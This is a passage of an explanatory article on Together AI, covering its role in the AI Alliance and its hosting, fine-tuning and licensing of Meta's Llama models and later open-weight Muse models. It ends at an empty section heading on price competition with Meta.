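# Together AI, the AI Alliance and Meta's Llama models

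## Together AI as a founding member of the AI Alliance

Together AI is an American cloud company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence and runs AI models for paying customers. Vipul Ved Prakash, its chief executive, founded it with Ce Zhang, Chris Ré and Percy Liang. Built In Singapore's directory entry *Together AI* gives the founding year as 2022. Language models, which are central to the business, read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. According to Salesforce Ventures, an investor in the company, customers can train their own models on Together's clusters of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, or pick an existing model from a list Together supports. They can also fine-tune the model they pick, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. Running the finished model to produce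 output is called inference, and a company that does this for a fee on its own computers is an inference provider.

Which models Together lists depends on access to their weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training, often many billions of them, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. OpenAI has kept the weights of its leading models to itself and sold access to the models. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models under its own licence. Models released this way are called open-weight. "Open-source AI" is a stricter and disputed label, which for many people also requires free use for any purpose and information about the training data.

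An inference provider depends largely on models that other firms release. Zhou (2024), in *Together AI*, a profile for the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, describes the high cost of training and operating models as a lasting barrier to entry. Each open-weight release gives Together a product that another firm paid to create, whereas it can host a closed model only if the maker agrees to hand over the weights. If the makers stopped publishing, or governments stopped them, Together's catalogue would soon be out of date. Together therefore has a commercial reason to favour open models, whatever its founders believe. Together AI's *About us* also lists "open and responsible development" among the company's values. The openness applies to the models, while the software that Together runs on top of its chips is proprietary, as Salesforce Ventures notes.

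### The launch of 5 December 2023

Together was already hosting Meta's Llama 2 when IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition to support open innovation and open science in AI. The alliance set out six objectives in its launch statement. Members would develop benchmarks and evaluation standards, with a catalogue of vetted safety and security tools. They would advance open foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, including multilingual and scientific ones. They would improve the software that lets developers use a wider range of AI chips, and they would support skills and exploratory research. They would also inform the public and policymakers about AI's benefits, risks and regulation, and run initiatives and events that encourage safe open development. The objectives on models and chips were the most directly relevant to Together's business, since the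 company hosts models and runs them on AI chips.

Member-run working groups were to take up all these areas, and a governing board and a technical oversight committee would set standards for the projects. Little of this existed at the launch. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, reported for Fortune that Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research lab, said the details of governance were still open and might lead to an external non-profit.

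The full list had 57 organisations, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Kind | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 10 | AMD, Dell Technologies, FPT Software, IBM, Intel, Meta, Oracle, Red Hat, ServiceNow, Sony Group |
| Start-ups and smaller companies | 15 | Aitomatic, Anyscale, Cerebras, Fenrir, Hugging Face, LangChain, LlamaIndex, OpenTeams, Quansight, Roadzen, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Silo AI, Stability AI, Together AI |
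| Universities and academic bodies | 20 | Cornell, Dartmouth, EPFL, ETH Zurich, Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Imperial College London, IIT Bombay, INSAIT, Keio, Mass Open Cloud Alliance, Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, New York University, Notre Dame, Rensselaer, TU Munich, UC Berkeley, University of Illinois, University of Texas at Austin, University of Tokyo, Yale |
| Public science bodies | 5 | Singapore's Agency for Science, Technology and Research, CERN, the International Centre for Theoretical Physics, NASA, the US National Science Foundation |
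| Non-profits | 7 | Cleveland Clinic, Fast.ai, Linux Foundation, MLCommons, NumFOCUS, Partnership on AI, Simons Foundation |

The Alliance's founding members did not include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic or Nvidia, but they did include Nvidia's rivals AMD, Intel and Cerebras. Weiss saw the Alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. PYMNTS's *IBM, Meta Launch 50+ Member Alliance Promoting Open-Source AI Development* found no overlap in membership with the Frontier Model Forum, the safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced that July.

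Together is on the announcement's full list of members but not in its headline, which names IBM, Meta and 31 other organizations before "and others". The headline includes some young companies, such as Anyscale, Hugging Face and Stability AI, but also leaves out New York University and LangChain. Together's omission is therefore only weak evidence of its standing, though it doesn't suggest a leading role either.

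Prakash contributed two sentences to the launch. He said that Together was joining because it believed in community and openness, which he called "the path to safe and responsible AI", and that it was "interested in building the platform to enable the open models community to thrive". He treated openness itself as the safeguard but gave no argument for this. Robert Nishihara, whose company Anyscale also sells infrastructure for running AI, was more guarded. He wanted work on ethics, governance and safety so that open-source communities could go on flourishing. Prakash's remark about a platform is also a fair description of Together's product, so his statement promoted the company's business as well as its principles. It did not commit Together to anything in particular.

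### What membership asked of a member

The Alliance required little else of its members. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that members would share tools and knowledge to help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". A company could therefore join and keep its own models closed. The launch statement mentioned no dues, minimum contribution or pledge to release anything.

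It contained no definition of "open" either. Sriram Raghavan, a vice-president for AI research at IBM, told Fortune that he did not yet want to give the Alliance a point of view on the word. He hoped that a working group would draw up a scale of openness and decide what had to be fully open. Members would start and run their own projects, which others could join as they saw fit, according to Lazzaro (2023) in *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate*.

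The Alliance's later guidance is firmer. An applicant should have its executives' support and be ready to put resources into significant projects, according to AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*. Members still choose the project, but they should take an active part in at least one focus area, and working groups expect them at regular meetings, according to AI Alliance's *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*.

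The AI Alliance charges nothing for membership of its community body, where members contribute time, talent or assets. Only the trade association it set up in 2025 charges dues. The Alliance has quoted annual rates of $1,250 for companies with fewer than 100 staff, $15,000 for those with 100 to 999 and $50,000 for larger ones. An "anchor member", by invitation only, pays $75,000 and gets a seat on the programme steering committee. Together became a founding member in 2023, before these arrangements existed, so its founding membership is not evidence that it pays dues or has staff on a project.

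### Boards and projects from 2024 to 2026

In its first enlargement, the AI Alliance added more than 20 members and opened two working groups, one on tools for AI safety and trust and one on policy advocacy. By mid-2025 it had more than 180 members. It then incorporated as two linked non-profits under US tax law: a 501(c)(3) charity to run research and education, and a 501(c)(6) trade association to run advocacy and work on industry standards (AI Alliance, 2025).

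Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative from Meta were to co-chair both boards. The other seats went to BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons and ETH Zurich on the research side, and to Aitomatic and ServiceNow in the trade association. Together AI had no seat on either board. A steering committee from 20 member organisations oversaw the projects, but the Alliance's announcement did not name the organisations.

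Meta's role soon became hard to see. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's seat on each board. In August the page listed Annunziata as chairman of the community body. By late November the five directors listed there came from Aitomatic, AMI Labs, MLCommons, Common Crawl and BrightQuery, with none from IBM, Meta or Together. The AMI Labs director was Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner, who had left Meta.

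Together's skills might suit the AI Alliance's projects, but the company is not among the leaders or contributors named on two of the Alliance's project pages. *Open Foundation Models and Data* covers the working group most relevant to Together's business and lists three leaders, from ServiceNow, Aitomatic and IBM. *About This Project* lists eleven members, including Cornell, IBM, Salesforce and Sony, as contributors to the Open Trusted Data Initiative, which builds pipelines for checking and processing datasets. The Alliance says it will add more names to that list.

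Together AI's absence from Project Tapestry is more telling. The AI Alliance (2026) launched the project in April, with LeCun as chief science advisor and more than 200 members. It is meant to let institutions in different countries train one large model without pooling their data. Each site trains a copy on its own data and sends only the updated weights to a shared core, which merges them. Every site then gets the improved model back and may build a version it owns outright.

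The organisers published a first result on 1 September 2026, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges made the result about a third worse. Unequal hardware also caused problems, as the better-equipped Indian site finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from its Australian peer. The consortium in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* includes two universities, Monash and Stony Brook, alongside India's BharatGen and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. Common Crawl, OpenMined and the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, are joining for the next stage. The organisers are looking for cloud companies to provide computing power. Together is not in the consortium, though the project would seem to suit it, since a company description carried by Built In Singapore calls its product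 "decentralized cloud services".

Together's current membership is unconfirmed. The AI Alliance lists ten well-known companies, out of more than 200 members, on its trade association's page. Together is not among them, but so short a list does not show that it has left. Together has no known role on the boards or in the leadership of the models group, and it is not among the named participants in these projects.

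### The policy record

The Alliance's lobbying is more relevant than its projects to Together's business. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how government should treat powerful models with widely available weights. The Alliance drafted a reply, which it announced in *Responding to the U.S. NTIA request for comment*. It wanted regulators to rely on independent evidence about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology, and to weigh that risk against the benefits of wider access.

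The agency received 362 comments. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* includes a selection of company replies, among them those of Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Databricks. It includes none from Together, which may have written one that the Initiative did not pick. In July 2024 the agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring for specific risks. The AI Alliance welcomed the conclusion and cited Llama as one example of what open weights can do.

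The AI Alliance opposed California's SB 1047, a bill to put safety duties on the developers of the largest models. It raised concerns in May 2024 and later argued for a veto, saying the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and increase reliance on proprietary systems. It opposed New York's RAISE Act on similar grounds. In a letter to the state's legislative leaders, the AI Alliance (2025) argued that developers of open models cannot control what others do with them, and that the bill would in effect ban the release of large open models in New York.

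The AI Alliance comes closest to describing Together in its March 2025 comment on the federal government's AI Action Plan. The Alliance listed a thriving trade of "cloud service providers serving open foundation models to enterprise customers" as one benefit of open models (AI Alliance, 2025). It asked the government not to put export controls on open models and to favour them in its purchasing where feasible.

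Some of the Alliance's positions are less clearly favourable to a host. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology drafted guidance on the misuse of powerful models, the AI Alliance objected that the draft put too much responsibility on a model's original developer. It wanted the guidance to cover deployers and users too, because they know what a model is for and are often better able to reduce the risk. That relieves Meta and IBM, which make models, but could give more of the duties to a company that runs the models for customers.

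None of these papers can be taken as Together's own view. The comments on the Action Plan and on misuse both carry a notice that the content is "not intended to reflect the views of any particular member organization". The statement on SB 1047 is written on behalf of "members of the AI Alliance" and the RAISE letter on behalf of the association, and no individual member is named as a signatory to either. Together is on record as supporting Meta's statement of July 2023 and an open letter of July 2026, but not as agreeing with the Alliance's papers.

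### Whose interests the Alliance served

Critics doubted from the first day that the Alliance was pursuing openness for its own sake. Lazzaro asked whether its plan to define degrees of openness might benefit incumbents, and singled out Meta. That summer, researchers had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". It looked to Lazzaro as if Meta had failed to meet the established ideals of open source and was now trying to change them.

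IBM's representatives answered that the field included more than the companies that dominated the news. Gil complained that a year of debate about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions", and pointed to about $100 million that IBM had committed to university research over five years. Raghavan said the members truly believed open methods were the right way to advance the technology and spread its benefits. Lazzaro acknowledged that CERN, the National Science Foundation and more than a dozen academic institutions gave the membership some balance.

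The list of founders is balanced, since 32 of the 57 were not companies. But membership does not let a university set the coalition's policy, and IBM and Meta chaired the Alliance's first boards. The trade association has since become open about its purpose. Its dues pay for policy work and lobbying, and it tells prospective members that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded".

Together has a clear interest in open models, though there is no sign that it steered the Alliance. As an inference provider, it needs weights it can download and a licence that lets it charge for running them. In the Action Plan comment, the Alliance used "open" to mean public weights under a permissive licence for research and commercial use, which is almost exactly what Together needs. The Alliance left out training data, which stricter definitions of open-source AI include but a host can do without.

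## Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1: what Together did with Meta's models

### RedPajama

Together began its work on Llama by trying to build a substitute. Meta released the first LLaMA models in February 2023 for non-commercial research only, which ruled them out for a company that sells inference. In April, Together and several partners, including groups at Stanford and ETH Zurich, started a project called RedPajama. They wanted to train a matching set of models and release them under a permissive licence for research and commercial use, according to Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023).

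The RedPajama team had to start with the training data, because Meta had described its data without publishing it. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, call the result a "best-effort reproduction". It has about 1.2 trillion tokens from seven sources, and nearly three quarters of them come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Meta had described each source in roughly one paragraph, and for Common Crawl it did not specify which snapshots of the web it had used or how its filter for poor pages worked. The team chose five snapshots, trained a filter on pages that Wikipedia cites, and set the cut-off to keep about as much text as Meta had. It also included Books3, a collection of books, but later withdrew it over copyright.

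To test the copy, the team trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points below Meta's LLaMA of the same size on HELM, a suite of language tests from Stanford. Weber and colleagues suspected two causes: Summit's older chips had forced them to train more cautiously, and Meta's description may have left out details that mattered. Other developers later used the data, including Snowflake for its Arctic model and Salesforce for XGen.

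Meta took no part in the project, though Together AI thanked it for "inspiring work on LLaMA". Together was more open than Meta had been, since it published the data itself.

### Llama 2 and a longer context

Llama 2 removed much of the commercial need for a substitute. Meta released it on 18 July 2023, free for research and business use. OpenUK (2023), a British body for open technology, pointed out the licence's best-known limit, which required companies with 700 million users to get a separate licence from Meta. The licence counted monthly users at the time of the release, so the limit was aimed at the largest technology companies and hardly affected Together or its customers. Everyone who used Llama 2 had to follow Meta's acceptable use policy.

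Meta did not name Together among its Llama 2 partners. At the launch, Meta (2023) called Microsoft its "preferred partner" and added that Llama 2 was available through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Hugging Face "and other providers". Ten days later Al-Dahle (2023), writing for Meta in *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*, listed a dozen partners and adopters, again without Together. Together appears in Meta's launch material only in a statement of support that Prakash signed. Meta did more for Anyscale, another small host. *Anyscale and Meta Collaborate to Advance the Llama-2 Ecosystem* (Nishihara and Spisak, 2023), a post by Anyscale's chief and Meta employee Joe Spisak, announced that the two companies were working together.

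On 28 July, Together released LLaMA-2-7B-32K, a version of the smallest Llama 2 model with a longer context length, the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Together raised the length from Meta's original 4,096 tokens, or several pages of text, to 32,768.

The obstacle was the way Llama represents word order. The software gives the model each token's position as a set of rotations, whose angles grow with the position number. Llama 2's training covered positions up to 4,096, and higher numbers lead to combinations of angles that the model never met in training, so its output deteriorates. Together used position interpolation, a method from Meta's researchers, which shrinks all the position numbers by the same factor:

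new position = old position × 4,096 / 32,768 = old position / 8

Token 32,768 then sits at position 4,096, and token 100 at position 12.5. Every token falls inside the range the model was originally trained on, but neighbouring tokens are an eighth of a step apart, so the model needs further training to handle this spacing. Together trained it on another 1.5 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of what Meta had used for Llama 2.

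According to Together AI's *Preparing for the era of 32K context* (2023), the choice of text also mattered in improving Llama 2. Three quarters of the first-phase mixture came from RedPajama, the data Together had collected to replace LLaMA. This portion emphasized books and scientific papers, and the rest consisted of exercises in filling in missing passages. Together left out texts shorter than 2,000 tokens. In a second phase, it packed as many worked examples as it could into each 32,768-token sequence to train the model to use material from far back in its input.

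The average score over 16 HELM tests rose from 0.489 to 0.522. Together ran these tests at the old context length, so they mainly check whether the change had damaged the model. Overall it had not, but about three quarters of the rise came from two tests of ranking search results, and scores fell on six of the 16.

A second test was closer to the purpose of the model. It posed a question along with a number of Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer. Together's accuracy scores were:

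| Model | 20 passages (2,900 tokens) | 50 passages (7,400 tokens) | 100 passages (14,800 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.245 | 0.215 (input cut to fit) | 0.193 (input cut to fit) |
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K | 0.315 | 0.246 | 0.223 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K, fine-tuned on the task | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.372 |

With 20 passages, the input already fit into Llama 2's original context, so the gain from 0.245 to 0.315 must come from the extra training, not the longer context. With 100 passages, the longer context by itself added only three points. Fine-tuning on the task raised the score far more at every length, and Together was about to sell fine-tuning.

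Together opened Llama 2 fine-tuning to customers on 18 August and, as a demonstration, released a model trained to follow instructions. It made the model partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It took 19,000 prompts from people's conversations with ChatGPT, discarded ChatGPT's answers, and had Llama-2-70B-Chat, Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, answer the prompts instead. It also added book summaries and the passage-search task to the training data. The code was fewer than 200 lines long and the training took a few hours, according to Together AI's *Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct* (2023).

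On short requests, the new model did about as well as Meta's own 7-billion chat model, with win rates of 70.4% and 71.4% respectively in an automatic comparison with an older OpenAI model. On long inputs, it roughly matched GPT-3.5-Turbo-16K, then OpenAI's long-context model, scoring 0.589 against 0.577 with 50 passages. The long-input comparison favored the new model because Together had trained it on the kinds of task in the test. Even so, Together was a small company that had taken Meta's weights and, within a month, produced something Meta did not offer.

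### Llama 3

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta (2024) named nine platforms that would carry the models: the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, IBM's WatsonX, Nvidia's NIM, the data companies Databricks and Snowflake, and the community sites Hugging Face and Kaggle. It also mentioned "model API providers" without naming them, and Together was one of these.

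Together described the relationship more warmly. According to Plushcap's *Together AI partners with Meta to release Meta Llama 3 for inference*, Together announced that it had partnered with Meta to release Llama 3 and offered an "industry-leading" speed of up to 350 tokens a second on the 8-billion-parameter model. Fireworks, a rival host, also announced that it was partnering with Meta, according to Plushcap, and Cloudflare described itself as a launch partner.

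Together's 350 tokens a second did not lead the industry for long. On 19 April the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 877 tokens a second for the same model at Groq, which runs models on chips it designed. Groq reported that this was more than twice the speed of any other host. Together's figure may well have been accurate, and it may have been the highest among companies that used Nvidia's chips.

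### Llama 3.1 and the meaning of "launch partner"

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, with new models of 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta considered the largest to be the first open-weight model to rival the best closed ones. All three had a context length of 128,000 tokens. Together offered them for inference on the day of release, and Together AI (2024) called itself "the launch partner for the Llama 3.1 models".

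Together was a launch partner for Llama 3.1, meaning that it offered the model on release day by arrangement with Meta. Calling it "the" launch partner is harder to justify, since Meta said in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) that "over 25 partners" had services ready that day. Meta singled out eight of them near the top of the announcement, including AWS, Nvidia, Databricks and Groq. Together appears in the acknowledgements at the end, 27th in an alphabetical list of 28 names. Still, this was more recognition than it received for Llama 2 and Llama 3, when Meta's launch announcements didn't name the company.

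The team behind vLLM, a free program for running language models, used similar wording. It said it was "excited to partner with Meta" and thanked Meta for a "pre-release partnership" that had let it test the model. Early access was probably the main benefit partners received. Without it, Together would have struggled to offer a tuned version of so large a model on the first day. Neither Together's announcement nor Meta's mentions exclusivity or payment.

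Meta's later remarks suggest that it had closer relations with bigger companies. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on an earnings call that AWS "especially did great work for this release", as quoted in Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg Underscores Importance Of Meta's Partnerships With Nvidia, Microsoft, Google*. At the end of August, Meta's *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI* (2024) named ten partners and left Together among the "others". The number of companies in Meta's early access programme had grown fivefold with Llama 3.1, so membership was less of a distinction.

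Together has an entry in Meta's *Deploying Llama 3.1 405B*, a guide to twelve companies that offer the model. The entries read like advertisements, and Meta evidently did not reconcile their claims. Fireworks is said to have "the fastest and most efficient" engine, Groq "the fastest AI inference" and Together "the fastest fully-comprehensive developer platform".

Nvidia endorsed Together more fully on the same day by making Together's inference software available to business customers on Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia vice-president Alexis Bjorlin also praised the software in Together's announcement.

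A Meta spokesperson said at the time that the company had no plans to start a competing business for corporate customers, according to NBC Chicago. This gave partners that hosted Llama some reason to expect that Meta would not undercut them.

### Speed and accuracy on the largest model

The 405-billion-parameter model was difficult to run because it did not fit on one standard server. Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the weights alone take up 810 gigabytes. A standard server of the period held eight Nvidia chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total, so a host had to spread the model over two servers.

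Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by storing its numbers with fewer bits. At 8 bits, the weights take up 405 gigabytes, which leaves 235 gigabytes for the working memory that grows with the length of the text. Meta published an 8-bit version for this reason. Together also used quantization in its Turbo service, and Vals AI's *Llama 3.1 Instruct Turbo (405B)* lists the model as 8-bit.

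Together combined this with speculative decoding. A large model normally produces one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read all the weights from memory. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model first drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The software keeps the tokens before the first one that fails the check and replaces that one with the large model's own choice. If only the first three of five drafted tokens pass, reading the weights once yields four tokens instead of one. The standard form of the method does not change how likely the large model is to produce any given output, so any loss of accuracy must come from elsewhere. Together said that its small drafting models were "based on RedPajama", the project from 2023.

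With these methods Together claimed up to 80 tokens a second on the 405-billion-parameter model and up to 400 on the 8-billion one, and speeds 1.9 to 4.5 times those of vLLM across the range. The comparison reflected speeds at the time, as the vLLM team called its first figures for Llama 3.1 preliminary and expected large improvements within weeks.

Outside measurements make the figure of 80 tokens a second believable. Cerebras, which makes specialised AI chips, later ran the same model at 969 tokens a second in a test by Artificial Analysis, and said this was 12 times the speed of the fastest cloud using graphics processors. That implies about 81 tokens a second for the fastest such cloud, whichever it was. SambaNova, another chip maker, reached 129 without reducing the model to 8 bits, but it limited the context to about 8,000 tokens, according to *High Gear for Llama 3.1 405B*. Together's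 claim to have the fastest engine on Nvidia's chips was therefore plausible, though other hardware was soon faster.

Accuracy is harder to settle. In the same announcement, Together promised "full accuracy" and, more modestly, quantization "closely matching" the 16-bit models. The general evidence on 8-bit models is favourable. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 family and found one common 8-bit format "effectively lossless". In the vLLM team's test on school mathematics problems, Meta's 8-bit version of the largest model got 95.4% right, against Meta's official 96.8% at 16 bits. The team called the drop minimal, but it means the share of wrong answers rose from 3.2% to 4.6%. Part of that gap could be due to chance or a difference in test conditions.

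None of this shows what a particular host delivers, because hosts differ in their software and settings as well as in the number of bits. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared answers from 31 Llama services at nine hosts, including Together, with answers from Meta's published weights to the same prompts. It used a statistical test to check whether both sets could have come from the same model, and 11 of the 31 services failed. The largest deviations were at Amazon Bedrock, for the 70-billion versions of Llama 3 and 3.1. The study did not cover the 405-billion model, on which Together had made its boldest claims. Percy Liang, a co-founder of Together, was one of the study's authors.

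Braintrust, which sells tools for testing AI applications, compared unnamed hosts of Llama 3.1. The host that was fastest overall was less accurate than a competitor on the two larger models. Together AI defended its service with results from AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark, and a speed chart from Artificial Analysis. For a buyer, Llama 3.1 on Together was a somewhat different product from the Llama 3.1 that Meta had tested, and the size of the difference depended on the task. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) is a study of how service still varies between hosts that offer a model under the same name.

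### The licence and the use of outputs

Llama 3.1's licence also lifted a restriction, which was useful to hosts. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences had prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any language model other than Llama. Together's instruction model of August 2023 was allowed because it was a Llama 2 model trained on the answers of another Llama 2 model, but under those licences a customer could not train a model from a different family in the same way.

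From Llama 3.1 on, Meta let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, but anyone who distributed a model made this way had to begin its name with "Llama". The limit of 700 million users stayed.

The new rule created a second market for the 405-billion-parameter model. Many customers would find it too slow or expensive for everyday use, but they could now pay a host such as Together to generate training examples with it and to fine-tune a smaller model on them.

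Meta added a restriction with Llama 3.2 by withholding the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies and individuals based in the European Union. According to Meta's guidance, companies based elsewhere may still offer products containing these models in the EU, so an American host such as Together could still serve European customers.

By May 2026, none of the hosts in Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* still offered the 405-billion-parameter model.

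## After Llama 3.1: Meta's change of course and Together's wider range of models

### From Llama 3.2 to Llama 4

Together continued to work closely with Meta for the rest of the Llama series. In September 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2, which included the first Llama models that could process images, and Together let developers use the 11-billion-parameter vision model for free. Meta also named Together, AWS, Databricks and a few others as partners on Llama Stack, a standard set of interfaces for building applications on Llama. The partners were preparing versions of Llama Stack for their business customers. This took more work than hosting the models, because Together had to fit its own service to Meta's interfaces.

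Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024 as a single 70-billion-parameter model. Meta presented it as nearly as good as the 405-billion-parameter model at a much lower cost, and Together hosted it too.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 in two versions, Scout and Maverick, and Together again offered them on release day. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Much of such a model consists of smaller networks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token. A host therefore does far less computing per token than it would for an ordinary model of that size, but it still needs enough memory for all 400 billion parameters.

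The release of Llama 4 damaged Meta's reputation. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had used unreleased versions of the model, fine-tuned for specific tasks, to raise its benchmark scores, and the general version did not do as well. Together could sell only the general version, so its customers could not get the models that had earned some of the published scores.

### Muse Spark

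Together could not host Meta's next model, Muse Spark, because Meta did not release its weights. Meta launched it on 8 April 2026 through its own website and app, with a private preview for selected developers. It was the first product of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division led by Alexandr Wang, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. The immediate loss to Together was probably modest. *Life After Llama* reported that Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools, and coding agents are now one of the main uses Together advertises.

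A second change affected Together more directly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business model. On 9 July 2026 Meta opened a paid service for Muse Spark 1.1, the first time it had charged businesses for access to one of its models, according to Quartz (2026). The service put Meta in competition with the companies that had hosted Llama, including Together.

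Meta returned to open weights a month later with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributed the change to the market, where inference had become expensive and businesses wanted control of the models they used. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the work. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Together AI's *Muse Glimmer* advertises the licence as Meta's most permissive to date. It allows Together to sell the model without Meta's permission, however large Together becomes.

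### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, the closed model it released in August, and added safety training, because a model that people run themselves lacks the protections built into Meta's own services. Muse Spark Open accepts text, images, audio and video, and has a context length of up to one million tokens.

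Muse Spark Open is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. It has about twice as many parameters as the largest Llama 3.1 model but uses roughly a tenth as many per token. LLM Gateway's *Together AI API* lists Together's version as quantized to 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, so its weights take up about 408 gigabytes. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needed almost the same amount at 8 bits. As with Llama 3.1, Meta's published scores may not apply exactly to the version Together sells.

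Those scores make the model valuable to an American host. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, compared results from Meta's own table. On JobBench, a test of agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, against 31.1 for Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Chinese models were better at coding. Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 also beat Muse Spark Open's 76.4. On MCP-Atlas, where a model must choose which of 220 software tools to use and in what order, Muse Spark Open scored highest in the table, with 89.2.

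Together was more prominent in this launch than in any of the Llama launches. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven platforms that offered the model that day, in alphabetical order, with Together last. A shorter list of "Hosted Inference Partners" at the end of the announcement is not alphabetical and puts Together AI first, followed by Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and OpenRouter. Being first may mean little, but at the Llama 3.1 launch Together was one of 28 names in the acknowledgements.

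The large clouds, by contrast, had become less prominent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft came first in Meta's lists of Llama hosts, but for Muse Spark Open, Meta mentions them only as places to download the weights. It presents specialist hosts as the companies selling the model ready to use.

### The $20 million rule

The weights come with a new Muse Model License, which Meta describes as having "limited commercial terms". Riley reported that developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. The license also requires products to carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. Meta had set similar labelling rules and bans for Llama, so the hosting rule is the main change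 for a company like Together.

Together is almost certainly over the threshold. Investors valued it at $3.3 billion in February 2025, and outside estimates already put its annualised revenue above $100 million. According to Riley, the rule counts a company's whole revenue, so Together would need an agreement even if Muse Spark Open brought in very little.

| Model | Release | Largest version (parameters) | What Together needs in order to sell it |
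|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 405 billion | Meta's standard licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 400 billion | Meta's standard licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | not published | not possible, as Meta kept the weights |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | a separate agreement with Meta |

The 700-million-user limit in the Llama licences never affected Together, which could download each model and charge for it without Meta's approval as long as it kept to the licence. With Muse Spark Open, Meta can ask a large host for a fee or a share of revenue, attach conditions, or refuse. A start-up below the threshold still has the freedom that Together had in 2023.

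Together presumably has such an agreement, since Meta calls it a partner and it was selling the model within a day. But Meta's announcement does not mention one, and any terms between the two companies are not public. The model's license is also less permissive than what the AI Alliance had in mind when it called models "open". Anyone can study Muse Spark Open or build on it, but selling access to it at scale requires Meta's permission.

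### Revenue sharing under Llama

Meta had taken money from some hosts before. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a newly unredacted filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit in which Richard Kadrey and other writers accused Meta of training Llama on pirated books. According to the writers' lawyers, Meta received a percentage of what companies hosting the model earned from Llama users. The filing did not identify the companies, so it doesn't show whether Together paid.

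The big cloud providers are the more likely payers. When Meta released Llama 2, Zuckerberg told investors that companies reselling the model, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, should give Meta part of the revenue. The licence's 700-million-user limit gave him a way to insist. Meta had no such leverage over Together, though Together might still have agreed to share revenue in return for early access or joint marketing. The Llama licence required only the largest companies to negotiate with Meta, and the Muse licence extends this to mid-sized hosts.

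### Competing with Meta on price

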